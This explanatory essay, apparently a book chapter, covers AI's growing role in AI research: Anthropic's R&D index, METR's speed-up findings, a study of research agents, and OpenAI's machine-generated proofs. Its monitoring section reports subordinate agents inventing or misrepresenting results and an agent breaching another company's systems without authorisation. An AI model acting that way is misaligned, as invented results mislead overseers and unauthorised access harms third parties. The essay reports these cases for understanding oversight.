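In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody else involved.

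By August, Claude led 26% of the AI R&D work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached level 5 in any of it. Business Today points out in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic isn't claiming Claude can build its own successor.

Claude also made the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk and that companies have no standard method for such measurements.

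Even with perfect ratings, the figure would be easy to misread, because a small improvement can move many tasks past a threshold. Suppose "most of a task" means more than half. If Claude did 45% of the work on a quarter of the tasks in February and 55% in August, and nothing else changed, the share of tasks it led would rise by 25 percentage points, but its share of all the work would rise by only 2.5.

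In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said the model was "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers. It also said Opus 5 hadn't crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerating research. Both statements are compatible with the index, since a person supervising an AI that does most of a task can still be indispensable.

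### Whether development has become faster

The index doesn't measure speed, and an AI could take over a task without finishing it any sooner. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the pace of development inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR calculated that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given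 a factor of 1.7, but METR's calculation included newer models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this number. Staff said AI mostly assisted them rather than contributing on its own. The 26% figure is consistent with that. If it represented a share of working time, and Claude finished that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, development would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the rest of the work too.

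Employees' own estimates were much higher, and in informal polls some thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

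METR also warned that the benchmark index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding.

METR's report is an outside judgement based on Anthropic's data, and readers can't check most of its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

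### Agents that ran their own research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research ability without relying on a company's records. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

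One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction program no longer resemble its training data. The reservoir controller has a similar problem when the climate changes. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing credit for experiments.

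The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents' main problem was how they tested their ideas. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested them in small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned them too readily. If a good idea succeeds in such an experiment only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failure will lose 70% of its good ones. The agent working on the detection problem rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector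 of the kind it wanted could exist. One of the original researchers called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers might use those judgements to train better researchers. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

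These agents seem not to have outgrown their creators' model of the world. They began with much the same ideas as people and were worse at recovering when those ideas failed. But the evidence is limited. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own methods. Several of the study's designers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers reran the detection problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They also don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising measurable scores, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could speed it up without getting better at the work they failed at here.

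Such observations can't settle whether a system has a decision-theoretic core, as the agents' spending illustrates. Both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviewers were still recommending rejection. An agent that maximised its chance of acceptance would normally have used the money if it expected any benefit. But Kirgis and colleagues think the agents misjudged what they could accomplish in a few hours. If so, the agents could have been maximising expected utility with bad estimates, as the reservoir program did. They could also have valued finishing early, or had no general rule for comparing options.

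### How people supervise thousands of agents

Kirgis and colleagues could read the records of a handful of agents, whereas about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000.

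Another system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 of these reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two records per 1,000, so people see roughly one in every one to two million.

A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out which, Anthropic would need to measure how often the monitor misses harmful actions, for instance by planting some as a test. Overseers who rely on such a monitor face the latent knowledge problem described earlier.

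Automated supervision worked in a small case. Kirgis and colleagues found five occasions when a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. But agents have sometimes taken serious actions that their developers hadn't authorised. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports one example, a breach of another company's systems during OpenAI's testing in July 2026.

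### Hundreds of proofs at once

The best examples of laboratory systems producing results their makers didn't already know come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

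Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers have to find any mistakes in the rest themselves.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of an error in a plus or minus sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A self-improving system that builds each change on earlier ones faces a similar danger, because a single undetected mistake can undermine everything that depends on it.

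Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds or what kinds of problem it fails on.

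OpenAI's attitude to checking seems to have changed with the number of results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, OpenAI said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that it took responsibility for their correctness. It described the October manuscripts as raw research data and accepted that some results without a Lean version might be wrong.

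Some manuscripts are also hard to understand. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI rubbish, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era. Both could be right, since a badly written proof may establish an important result.

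How independently the model worked is less clear. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because those questions are so specialised or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Choosing its own questions would be a step towards the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at.

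### What a computer check leaves unchecked

Lean allows people to trust a proof they can't follow, provided they know what it proves. Suppose someone wants to formalise the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes only that some even number above 2 is. Lean will accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a complete proof. The reasoning is correct, but only a person who compares the Lean statement with the intended claim will notice the mistake.

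In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean version doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the computer check supports the result, but not the written argument that people are trying to learn from.

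Like AlphaGo Zero, the model reached these results within a framework that people supplied. Mathematicians know which axioms they accept and what counts as a valid step, so a computer can check a proof however strange it seems. The reservoir engineers have no comparable way to check a new theory of floods.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has given it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Withholding the proof prevents a false result from spreading, but it also means that only a few people can look for errors. People found the sign error in the October manuscripts within a day because anyone could read them.
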